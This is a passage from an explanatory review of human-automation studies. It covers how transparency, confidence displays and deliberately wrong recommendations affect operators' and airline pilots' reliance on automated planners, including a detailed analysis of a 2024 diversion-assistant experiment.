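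In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied how often the Recommender's advice was correct and told participants the rate before each block of missions. They also varied how much of its reasoning the display showed. When the display showed little reasoning, participants rejected more good advice from the less reliable Recommender. Showing more reasoning reduced this underreliance and also helped participants reject the less reliable Recommender's bad advice. Participants accepted more bad advice from the more reliable Recommender, and showing more reasoning did not prevent this.

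Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants who knew the Recommender was usually right did not examine its reasoning closely enough to notice when it was wrong. Saving effort this way would be sensible on average, and NASA's pilots did something similar when they saw a high success probability. It also means that the explanation helped least when an operator would be least prepared for an error.

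Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft replaced the hit rate with a confidence label on each recommendation. They gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, on how much weight the mission gave each criterion, and on conditions along the way, such as rain. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. In every mission, students saw how it had assessed the importance of the three criteria, and in half of them they also saw how it had made its calculations, which conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effect. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

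The fuller reasoning helped the students accept good advice and reject bad advice. With it, they also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the Recommender more. The labels had no overall effect on any of these measures and did not change how useful the reasoning was.

The students were generally more cautious when the Recommender was only somewhat confident than when it was highly confident. They rejected more bad advice, but also more good advice, and they took longer to decide and found the decisions harder. The researchers had thought that low confidence might prompt people to consult the explanation when it mattered most. The slower decisions suggest that the students did examine it more closely, but if so, this made little difference to how much it helped them.

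One reason may be that the label "somewhat confident" does not make clear whether to accept the advice. A student who rejected the advice had to take the other vehicle, so rejecting it made sense only if it was more likely to be wrong than right. If somewhat confident advice was right in 60 per cent of cases, for example, a student who rejected it because of the label alone would have been wrong 60 per cent of the time. The pilot in the worked example would have a similar problem, because he needs to know whether the planner's confidence is above or below 80 per cent and could not work this out from a verbal label.

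These results differ from McGuirl and Sarter's, but the two experiments also differed in design. McGuirl and Sarter compared changing confidence information with a fixed figure, and their pilots received that information in more detail and could see whether their actions were working. The students' explanation was also unusually easy to check. The display showed which conditions the Recommender had considered, and a map on the same screen showed the conditions that applied, so the students could compare the two in a few seconds. A pilot whose planner has no record of a no-fly zone would find nothing on the display to compare with the planner's reasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation can be more useful than a confidence label when the operator can check it, but much weaker evidence about diversions.

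Two later studies varied how operators receive such information. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that letting operators choose how much of the reasoning to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships, and told some participants beforehand which features of the situation it took into account. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. Such a briefing doesn't tell operators how often the aid is right, but it could help them recognise when an unusual case depends on something the aid leaves out. Ho and colleagues told all their pilots that the planner had no information about the passengers, so the effect of that briefing is unknown.

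### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Showing pilots the planner's confidence is useful only if the figure is roughly accurate. A planner's confidence is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the recommendations it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right. Even then, about one in ten of those recommendations is wrong, and a pilot who sees the high figure has less reason to look for the error.

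Behzad and colleagues built this problem into their experiment. One group of participants saw the model's confidence in each suggestion. Another saw its accuracy for similar people and its overall accuracy, which was 80 per cent. The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose the cases so that the displayed figure was below 80 per cent for four of these errors, giving participants reason to doubt the suggestion, and misleadingly high for the other four. The table gives the odds of following a suggestion, relative to participants who saw only the suggestions.

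| | Told the overall accuracy | Shown confidence | Shown accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | × 1.32* | × 2.06* | × 2.23* |
| Suggestion wrong, figure low | × 1.38 | × 0.61* | × 0.55* |
| Suggestion wrong, figure high | × 1.31 | × 2.79* | × 1.88* |
| Average share of correct decisions | 79.6% | 82.5% | 81.5% |

\* Statistically significant (p < 0.05).

Participants caught more of the wrong suggestions when the confidence figure was appropriately low, and fewer when it was misleadingly high. By these odds, someone who would otherwise have followed 80 per cent of the wrong suggestions would follow about 71 per cent with the low figure and about 92 per cent with the high one. The models appear to treat each participant's decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results, but the pattern is what one would expect if people took the figures seriously.

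Participants who saw the model's confidence still made more correct decisions than people who worked without the model, mainly because they followed correct suggestions more readily and most suggestions were correct. In an aircraft, however, accepting a few more wrong suggestions could outweigh many small improvements, especially if a high confidence figure made the pilot less likely to notice the errors.

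The worked example shows how accurate a warning has to be. Suppose the planner displays low confidence in a share *s* of unusual cases and, by mistake, in a share *f* of ordinary ones, and the pilot decides for himself whenever he sees it. In an unusual case, taking over raises his chance of being right from 50 to 80 per cent. In an ordinary case, it lowers the chance from 95 to 80. Compared with accepting everything, the change in correct decisions per 100 is

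20 × 0.30 × *s* − 80 × 0.15 × *f* = 6*s* − 12*f*.

The warning therefore helps only if it appears more than twice as often in unusual cases as in ordinary ones. If it appears in half of the unusual cases and a tenth of the ordinary ones, the pilot makes 87.8 correct decisions in 100, compared with 86 if he accepts every recommendation. If it appears in three tenths of the ordinary cases instead, he makes 85.4 and would do better to ignore it.

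Missing warnings can also do harm. A pilot who recognised half of the unusual cases himself, and decided those without the planner, would make 89 correct decisions with no confidence display. If the planner then displayed high confidence in every case and he stopped looking for unusual ones, his total would fall back to 86.

The confidence a planner displays is especially likely to be too high when the planner lacks a relevant fact, because it calculates that confidence from the same data as its recommendation. If its data don't include a no-fly zone around an airport, the zone won't lower its confidence in sending an aircraft there. Behzad and colleagues make a similar point about their model, whose confidence score came from its own internal calculations and did not imply that the model could recognize why it might be wrong.

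As an alternative, they trained a second model to predict where the first would make mistakes, used it to sort people into groups, and displayed the share of each group that the first model had judged correctly. Participants who saw these figures followed the misleading suggestions somewhat less than those who saw the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second model correctly predicted whether the first had made a mistake only 66 per cent of the time.

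A flight planner could show its record in a similar way, such as how often its recommendations for medical diversions at night had turned out well. This would require many past cases, and someone would have to judge whether the planner had been right in each. Diversions are too rare for one pilot to collect enough cases, but an airline could pool them from its whole fleet or run the planner on simulated ones. The planner would still have no record to show for an emergency unlike any of these cases.

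## Mission planners for uninhabited vehicles: experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Several experiments on planning missions for uninhabited vehicles included recommendations that the researchers knew to be bad, which NASA's experiments with airline pilots did not. In a typical experiment, a student acts as the operator of a group of drones, ground robots or boats. A planner recommends one plan for a mission and offers a second, and the student chooses between them. The researchers design each mission so that one plan is right, and they make the planner recommend the wrong one in a fixed share of cases. This lets them count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Students usually accepted more of the good advice when they had fuller displays, but only some experiments found that they also rejected more of the bad advice.

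### What the planner proposes, why, and what it expects

Many of these displays follow a model that Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed in 2014. It draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives a situation, understands it, and projects what will happen next. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, set out what a planner should display to support each of these:

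- **Level 1:** what the planner is doing or proposing, including its goals and its current plan.
- **Level 2:** why it proposes this, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain its predictions are.

The levels are independent, so a display can include level 3 without level 2. NASA's Value display, for example, gave pilots a success probability without reasons, and the Logic display then added the reasons. Most of the vehicle experiments added the levels in order, so they can show what predictions add to reasons, but not whether predictions alone would have been enough.

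Chen and colleagues later extended the model to include information passing from the operator to the planner. In their hypothetical example, a planner lists three constraints behind its plan. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, and tells the planner to ignore it. Without the list, he might never have realised that it was making the plan worse. An explanation is most useful in a case like this, where the mistake is visible on the screen. If the planner had left out a constraint that did matter, the operator would have had to notice that something was missing.

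### Three wrong recommendations in every eight

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students who had to defend a military base. The planner recommended a first and second choice of plan, each specifying which vehicles to send and by what route. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The plainest display described the two plans, the next added the planner's reasons, and the fullest added its predictions and their uncertainty. The displays presented this information through text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map.

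In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because the planner lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A diversion planner would fail in a similar way if it had no record of a no-fly zone.

The students performed best with the fullest display. Chen and colleagues report that the students' trust was also best calibrated with this display, meaning that they followed the planner when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. Students also rated the planner's ability to suggest and make decisions more highly as the display became fuller. Neither their response times nor their workload increased. This experiment offers some of the clearest support for transparency among those on planners that recommend a course of action, because trust and decision quality rose together.

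However, the planner was wrong unusually often. A student who accepted every top recommendation would have been right only 62.5 per cent of the time, so students had good reason to read the display carefully. An operator whose planner is nearly always right has much less reason to do so. Each student also saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so the evidence on rejections is coarse.

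The fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with three displays to separate them. The first gave the plan and the reasons for it, the second added the predictions, and the third also added the uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but this time students took longer to respond when the display was fuller. The researchers had also moved much of the information into a panel of text and sliding scales below the map, so the new layout may have contributed to the delay.

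### Uncertainty can improve decisions without raising trust

Showing uncertainty seems to affect trust differently from showing reasons or predictions. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers and colleagues reported that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that depicting uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which operators' trust rose as the display showed more information, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

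Another experiment that Chen and colleagues describe fits this pattern. Participants watched for threats in a simulated infantry mission while keeping track of a robot that carried the squad's supplies. They trusted the robot most when its display included all three levels but not the uncertainty. Adding the uncertainty lowered trust slightly, though not significantly, and did not help them understand or predict what the robot would do. These participants only had to monitor the robot, whereas Stowers and colleagues' students had to decide whether to accept an automated planner's plans. The students performed best with the display that included uncertainty.

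A designer who judged displays by trust ratings alone might therefore remove the uncertainty information, even though the students who saw it made the best decisions. That would be a mistake if the goal was calibrated reliance. When a planner shows that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed is uncertain, the operator has a reason to hesitate, which may lower his trust rating while improving his choice.

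### Better discrimination without catching more errors

In the University of Western Australia experiments, students also chose between two plans, but their planner, the Recommender, made a different kind of mistake. It either left out a condition that affected a vehicle, such as rain on its route, or miscalculated that condition's effect. With the fuller display, students could find an omission by comparing the Recommender's reasoning with the map.

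Even so, the fuller display did not change the share of bad advice that the students rejected. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that it made their 131 students better overall at distinguishing good advice from bad, but the improvement came from accepting more of the good recommendations.

These statements are compatible because of how researchers measure discrimination. If *H* is the share of good recommendations a student accepts, and *F* the share of bad ones,

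*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A more negative *c* means a stronger general tendency to accept. Suppose a student accepts 30 per cent of the bad recommendations with either display, but the fuller one raises his acceptance of good recommendations from 88 to 92 per cent. His *d′* rises from 1.70 to 1.93, and his *c* falls from −0.33 to −0.44. By these measures he has become better at telling good advice from bad and also more inclined to agree, although he has not caught a single additional error.

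Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues ran two further experiments with the Recommender in 2025, then pooled the results with those of four earlier experiments from their laboratory. The table shows the effect of the fuller display compared with the plainer one.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Discrimination (*d′*) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **131 students (2024)** | More | No significant difference | Better | Higher |
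| **73 students (2025)** | More (92% against 88%) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not compared |
| **88 students (2025)** | More | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| **Six experiments pooled** | More | No significant difference | Better | Higher |

In the pooled results, students with the fuller display also decided faster, reported a lower workload and were more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The fuller display was a success by most measures, but it did not help students reject bad advice, which is the main reason for having a person check the planner.

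How much this matters depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. In the experiment with 73 students, the Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time, so a four-point rise in correct acceptances produced 3.2 more correct decisions in every 100. Correct rejections would have had to fall by 16 points to cancel that gain. But if accepting a bad plan did four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a fall of only four points would be enough. The students' correct rejections were lowest with the fuller display. The difference was not significant, but with only ten bad recommendations per display for each student, the experiment could easily have missed a real fall of four points.

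The pooled analysis may also overstate the benefits of transparency. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*, found that greater transparency made operators worse at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that these operators became more inclined to agree with the planner and rejected less of its bad advice. All four earlier experiments in the pool had found better discrimination, so this one cannot have been among them, although Shayne Loft worked on both this study and the pooled analysis. There may have been a good reason to leave it out, since the pool covered only experiments with the same or a very similar task, but including it would have made the average effect on discrimination smaller. Bhaskara also concluded, in a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group,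 that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

Students rejected more bad advice in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but not in these, perhaps because bad advice was more common there and led them to examine the planner's reasons more critically. It was given in 37.5 per cent of missions, compared with 20 or 25 per cent in the experiments in the table. Gegoff and colleagues varied the Recommender's reliability directly, which should help to test this explanation, but the accounts of their results conflict. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft write in one place that transparency improved the rejection of bad advice from the less reliable Recommender, and in another that it made no difference to correct rejections. In their abstract, Gegoff and colleagues claim only that transparency removed the additional underreliance caused by low reliability.

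The kind of mistake may also matter. Mercado and colleagues' students had to compare the planner's reasons with an order or an intelligence report, which might plainly contradict them. The Western Australian students had to check the Recommender's arithmetic. With the plainer display, they had to work out the vehicles' scores themselves and could have found some of the errors that way. The fuller display gave them the finished calculation, which was quicker to accept than to redo. That would explain why they decided faster with it but didn't catch more mistakes.

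Gegoff and colleagues checked whether their 193 participants understood the advice they accepted. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and an acceptance counted as correct only if they got both right. Sometimes the Recommender used wrong information but still picked the right vehicle. Agreement rates alone would not show whether a participant had noticed the error and accepted the advice because the error did not affect the result. Participants made more correct acceptances when the Recommender showed more of its reasoning, even by this stricter standard.

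### Risk, time pressure and the decision to check

Operators should check advice more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, tested whether they do by making some decisions worth more money than others. Participants could verify the planner's advice with a calculator, but using it incurred a penalty. When the risk was high, they verified more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload.

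A more transparent display did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but it led them to check less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit. NASA's pilots had also checked less when they saw a success probability, but nobody knew whether their decisions suffered. Here the researchers knew the right answers and found no overall change in accuracy, so they have a stronger case for calling reduced checking a benefit. However, overall accuracy can stay the same while one kind of mistake becomes more common and the other less common, as the Western Australian results show.

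In the later experiment with 73 students, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used the same kind of financial penalty, but this time higher risk did not make participants more accurate or more likely to reject bad advice. In part of the experiment, the students could choose between the plainer and fuller displays for each mission. They chose the fuller one 39 per cent of the time, and 12 of the 73 never did. They tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, but not for those where a mistake would cost more. If pilots behaved similarly, they would open an explanation when a diversion looked complicated, and perhaps leave it closed when the diversion looked simple but rested on bad data.

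Time pressure makes advice harder to check, and an explanation might help by making checking quicker. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note, however, that in earlier experiments fuller displays did not prevent accuracy from falling under high time pressure or with a second task. Pilots who have to divert may face both, as the crew of the Qantas A380 did.

### Experiments with routes

The RoboLeader experiments resemble an en-route diversion more closely, because the operator had to decide whether to change a route. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and a planner called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received both the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour.

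In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not the proposed one. Wright and colleagues, whose results Chen and colleagues summarise, found that giving RoboLeader's reason improved participants' choice of route and made them less complacent, meaning less ready to accept RoboLeader's advice uncritically. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit. Chen and colleagues think participants may have found the age ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog is still there or that it has probably cleared.

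Participants who received the reason alone had lower trust than those who received no reason or a reason with its age. The group that made the best decisions therefore had the lowest trust, the reverse of what Mercado and colleagues found.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer helped and even seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Because participants could compare the routes themselves, a reason for changing added little to what they could already see. An airline pilot can usually look up the weather at several airports, so he may gain less from a brief reason than someone who knows about only one option.

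*Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* reports another experiment, in which Chien, Lewis and colleagues compared 120 participants each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Participants had to keep five drones from colliding or entering hazardous areas while also identifying targets. One version of the software highlighted a predicted conflict and left the operator to find a new route. A second asked for permission to reroute a drone without showing the conflict, and a third showed the conflict and asked for permission to reroute.

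Chien and colleagues expected participants to trust the planner more and accept more of its requests when they could see the conflict. They also expected trust to influence compliance less in that case, and they use a thermostat as an example. Its owner can see what it will do and why if it displays the room temperature, the setting and whether the furnace is on, but can only trust it if it displays nothing. They report that the results confirmed their predictions. This supports the view that trust matters most when operators cannot check the automation. Trust would then be especially important when a planner's data are incomplete in ways the display does not reveal.

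The conflict detector was 90 per cent reliable, and all the planner's errors came from false alerts. Accepting a bad request therefore led to an unnecessary detour, and most requests were sound. Under these conditions, a general rise in compliance is largely beneficial, but it is not evidence that participants recognised the false alerts.

Chien and colleagues also predicted that Turkish participants would be less willing to accept unexplained requests and that Taiwanese participants would be more willing. The results matched these predictions too, but the researchers could not separate national culture from other differences between the groups. For instance, the American students were studying information science, while the others were studying business.

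In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues (2018) applied Chen's model to an assistant for planning missions with several vehicles. Situation awareness and performance improved, but the researchers could not confirm a change in trust from the questionnaires. In NASA's 2016 experiment, by contrast, pilots reported more trust without a significant change in agreement.

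*Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) tested whether displays helped people understand how a robotic combat vehicle planned its route. Participants drew the route they expected the vehicle to take. In nearly all trials, their drawings were closer to the actual route when the display showed the planned path instead of only a line to the destination. A second display compared routes on criteria such as the risk of roadside bombs, and all but one participant understood the vehicle's priorities better with it. That understanding would help someone decide whether to accept a route, but the researchers did not measure acceptance or test whether participants used the planner's advice better.

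### From students to experienced pilots

Students have to learn the task during the experiment, and this affects the results. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues gave 88 students three blocks of 50 missions each, the fuller display made no difference to accuracy in the first block. In the last block, students with the fuller display were better at telling good advice from bad than those with the plainer one. People may need a lot of practice before they can use an explanation well. Pilots in NASA's 2016 experiment had only 12 diversions with each display, and real diversions are rare. Flying would not give them practice in reading a particular planner's reasons, so an airline would probably have to provide that practice in a simulator.

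After every mission, the Western Australian researchers also told the students whether the Recommender had been right, so they could learn what its mistakes looked like. Pilots would lack this feedback, because a pilot who accepts a planner's airport and lands safely never finds out whether another would have been better. There may not even be a single right answer. Perelman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people and software planned routes together and converged on between two and six kinds of solution, each of which could be reasonable depending on what the person or software prioritized.

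In other respects, pilots should do better than the students. They know what a thunderstorm can do and which airports can repair their aircraft, and they have far more at stake than part of a bonus. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also cite studies of experts in fields such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which generally found that transparency improves performance. But expertise does not remove the problem, as the airline pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio showed. The effects would probably differ in size among pilots, but pilots, like the students, could be more ready to agree with a recommendation when it is well explained.

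Mercado and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the case of a pilot who knows something the planner does not. Their students rejected more bad advice when they could see the planner's reasoning, which is encouraging. But the students were given the intelligence reports and the commander's wishes that made the planner's advice wrong in three of the eight missions. A pilot in an emergency may have to recall such information unprompted.

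## The 2024 diversion-assistant experiment with 32 airline pilots

Zhang and colleagues tested whether airline pilots recall such information when a planner recommends an airport without taking it into account. In their main scenario, Hamburg airport closes and the planner recommends Hanover. The planner's data leave out the other flights to Hamburg, which also have to land somewhere and will soon fill Hanover. Six of the eight pilots in the group with recommendations chose Hanover without considering these flights, compared with one of eight in a group that had the same data but no recommendations.

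### Four versions of the planner

The researchers worked at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, and at LMU Munich and Airbus, among others. The 32 pilots flew for four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and ten had never made a diversion. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the planner on a tablet beside it. A map showed the surrounding airports, and a table listed each airport's runway, weather and facilities, along with the flight time there and the fuel left on arrival.

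Each group of eight pilots used a different version:

- **Baseline:** The map and table appeared only in an emergency, with the nearest airports first.
- **Recommendations:** In an emergency, the planner sorted the airports by its own score and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow highlights in the table meant that an airport barely met a criterion, and red ones that it did not.
- **Hints:** The table was available throughout the flight, with yellow and red highlights for possible problems at nearby airports. In an emergency the highlights changed to suit it. A crosswind of 16 knots, for example, might matter only after an engine failure. The planner did not recommend an airport.
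- **Both:** Pilots had the hints in normal flight and the recommendations in an emergency.

The score was a weighted sum:

*score* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is the airport's mark on one criterion, such as fuel on arrival, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The mark rises slowly when an airport exceeds the requirement and drops steeply when it falls short. For example, if an airport gains one point for every 100 kg of fuel above the requirement and loses three for every 100 kg below it, a 500 kg surplus adds 5 points and a 500 kg shortfall subtracts 15. The formula adds the weighted marks, so large surpluses on other criteria can make up for a serious shortfall unless the weights prevent it. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner instead multiplied its probabilities, so a single hopeless condition could rule out a runway.

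The researchers tuned the function by hand, without machine learning, but it used so many criteria that a pilot could hardly work out why one airport ranked above another. The highlights were meant to make the ranking more transparent by showing which criteria counted against an airport, though they did not show how heavily. Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria, such as by accepting less fuel on arrival, and see how the ranking changed.

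### Reasoning backward and forward

Many airlines train pilots to decide in six steps, abbreviated as FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The dash marks a pause before the decision. A planner that recommends an airport starts at the decision step. The pilot may then start from that airport and look for reasons against it, which Zhang and colleagues call reasoning backward. A pilot who reasons forward starts from the situation, collects and compares options, and may settle on a favourite before looking at the planner's choice.

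The direction of reasoning matters most when the planner lacks a fact. A pilot who checks Hanover against the table will find little wrong with it, and nothing in the table will remind him of the traffic. If he starts from the closure of Hamburg, he may well wonder where the other flights will land. The researchers expected hints to encourage forward reasoning, because pilots would already know the surrounding airports when something went wrong. They took the idea from earlier interviews in which pilots described looking ahead for places to land.

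All the pilots worked through the same three scenarios in the same order, thinking aloud. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London, and the planner recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers had designed this as a sound recommendation to establish some trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. All eight pilots in the recommendations group began with the planner's first few options, while pilots given hints more often came up with their own.

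In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The planner recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected some resistance, because four other pilots they had consulted about the scenarios beforehand would have gone to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight in the baseline group. Many said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

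The recommendations could hardly improve decisions in these two scenarios because pilots without them mostly chose the same airports. The experiment was therefore much better suited to detecting harm from poor advice than benefit from good advice.

The pilots' comments fit the idea that hints encourage forward reasoning, at least in the medical emergency. Several pilots with hints had already settled on Casablanca in case they had to land quickly, and those who also received recommendations took the planner's choice as confirmation. Their preparation was less useful in the other scenarios. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine while the aircraft flew on, and few had prepared for an airport closure that left them plenty of time.

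### Hamburg closes

The third flight, from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg, was about an hour from its destination when a power cut closed the airport for at least several hours. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections to it. The researchers made Hanover even more tempting by giving Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly worse, though workable, weather. In an earlier study, a pilot had told the team about a similar real case in which Hanover ran out of room.

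Pilots who asked what their airline wanted learned that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Those who mentioned traffic at Hanover, or said they would ask air traffic control about it, were told that the airport was running out of capacity. The researchers counted choosing Hanover as overreliance if the pilot had not considered traffic.

| Pilots, out of 8 per version | Baseline | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
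|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Avoided Hanover because of its traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Six pilots with recommendations made this choice, compared with one without them, giving a relative risk of overreliance of 6. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.02 when counting only differences in the predicted direction (a one-sided test), and the two-sided p is about 0.04. If one of the six pilots had chosen another airport, the one-sided p would have been about 0.06. The usual correction for the researchers' three comparisons would also raise the original one-sided p to about 0.06.

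For hints, the relative risk was 4 (interval 0.56 to 28.40, p = 0.14), and for hints and recommendations together it was 3 (0.39 to 23.07, p = 0.28). Groups of eight are too small to show whether these increases were real, or whether hints protect pilots from the effect of recommendations. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, nevertheless reports that hints led to less overreliance than recommendations. Four of the eight pilots given hints overrelied, compared with six of the eight given recommendations, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 60 per cent of the time by chance.

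The pilots' choices of Berlin are stronger evidence that the recommendations version influenced them. Seven of the eight baseline pilots went there and none in the recommendations group did. A difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 700 experiments. That figure overstates the certainty because this comparison was chosen after the results were known, but the difference is very large.

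It is less clear whether recommendations stopped pilots from thinking about the traffic. Five baseline pilots avoided Hanover because of the traffic, compared with two pilots who had recommendations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 16 per cent of the time. The other two baseline pilots who avoided Hanover preferred Berlin because it was closer. They avoided the trap without noticing it, perhaps helped by a table that listed the nearest airports first.

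The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from within the recommendations group. None of the five pilots who considered the recommended airports first thought of the traffic, while two of the three who ignored the recommendations did. But those three may have been more careful pilots, who were more likely to think of the traffic whatever the planner showed them.

Every pilot had also seen either two reasonable recommendations or none before the poor one. This fixed order may have made pilots less wary, as it may have in the 1990s experiments, where the poor route came third. But the researchers had told all the pilots that the planner ignored anything missing from the table, which gave them some reason to look further.

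### Red highlights on slightly wet runways

Four pilots in the hints group chose Hanover although nobody had recommended it to them. One reason may have been the colour of a table cell. Some airports, including Berlin, had a braking action of "medium to good", meaning their runways were slightly wet. Pilots using the baseline version dismissed this in a few words or did not mention it. The other versions showed this rating in red, and many pilots found it hard to ignore even though they considered the braking action acceptable. One pilot said she had looked at Hanover because with red "it doesn't look so good".

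The highlight correctly showed that the runway missed the planner's criterion. But that criterion was stricter than the pilots' own, and the red cell made a minor drawback look serious. The highlights could also make Berlin look worse, but they covered only the criteria in the table and so could not alert pilots to the traffic at Hanover.

The experiment cannot show how much the highlights contributed to overreliance on recommendations, because no group saw recommendations without them. The recommendations version differed from the baseline in its marked airports, sorting, highlights and editable criteria. The highlights may have made the recommendations more convincing, or pilots might have followed bare recommendations even more readily. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have needed another group with the same recommendations and sorting but no highlights.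 They also did not give the pilots a trust questionnaire, so the results cover agreement and reliance but not trust.

### Decision times

The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot opened the planner, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds faster than the baseline group (p = 0.066), those with hints 99 seconds faster (p = 0.025) and those with both 119 seconds faster (p = 0.006).

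In the medical emergency, the baseline group was about as fast as the groups with only recommendations or only hints, since many pilots just checked the nearest airport. Pilots with both recommendations and hints were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, with an interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster (p = 0.073). Zhang and colleagues rely on this result to conclude that hints make recommendations quicker to use, but it falls short of the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. When Hamburg closed and there was no urgency, the versions made no reliable difference (p = 0.66).

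Pilots given only recommendations were no faster than pilots given hints in any scenario. The researchers suggest that reviewing the recommendation used up the time it had saved, and one pilot feared he would "need ages to figure it all out". Pilots with hints could also study the table for a couple of minutes before timing began. That would be a benefit on a quiet flight, but it means that some of the time saved in the emergency had been spent beforehand.

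### What the pilots wanted to know

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the planner took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stop margin (the runway left after the aircraft stops) allowed for a technical failure. Far fewer asked how the planner worked. Three wanted to know why it recommended a particular airport, four how it weighted the criteria, and four why it highlighted something. Half the pilots never saw a recommendation, which would have reduced the number who asked about one.

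Explaining the scoring function would not have answered the most common questions. The pilots needed to know what each number meant before they could judge whether it suited their situation. The same kind of information might have helped with Hanover, but the general warning about missing data evidently did not help enough. A note beside the recommendation, explaining that the planner had not considered diverted traffic, would have been more specific, but the experiment did not test one.

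When the planner did not recommend the airport they preferred, some pilots edited its criteria, relaxing those they thought unimportant until it did, and then took the result as confirmation. As with the sliders in NASA's ground-station trial, agreement produced this way is not independent support for the pilot's choice. One pilot could not get his preferred airport recommended, which made him think further about his choice.

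When asked about the greatest benefit, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of so much information, which even the baseline version provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All accepted the highlights in principle. Several suggested that the planner should withhold its recommendation until the pilot had decided. One captain compared this to his own practice of letting the first officer speak before he reveals which airport he favours, so that the first officer can catch his mistakes.

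### Advice and constraints in a helicopter

An experiment at Delft University of Technology compared advice with a display that showed the limits on a route and left the choice to the pilot. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) asked eight helicopter pilots to fly between waypoints in a simulator, avoiding bad weather and using as little fuel as possible. Each pilot used three displays, and the order varied between pilots.

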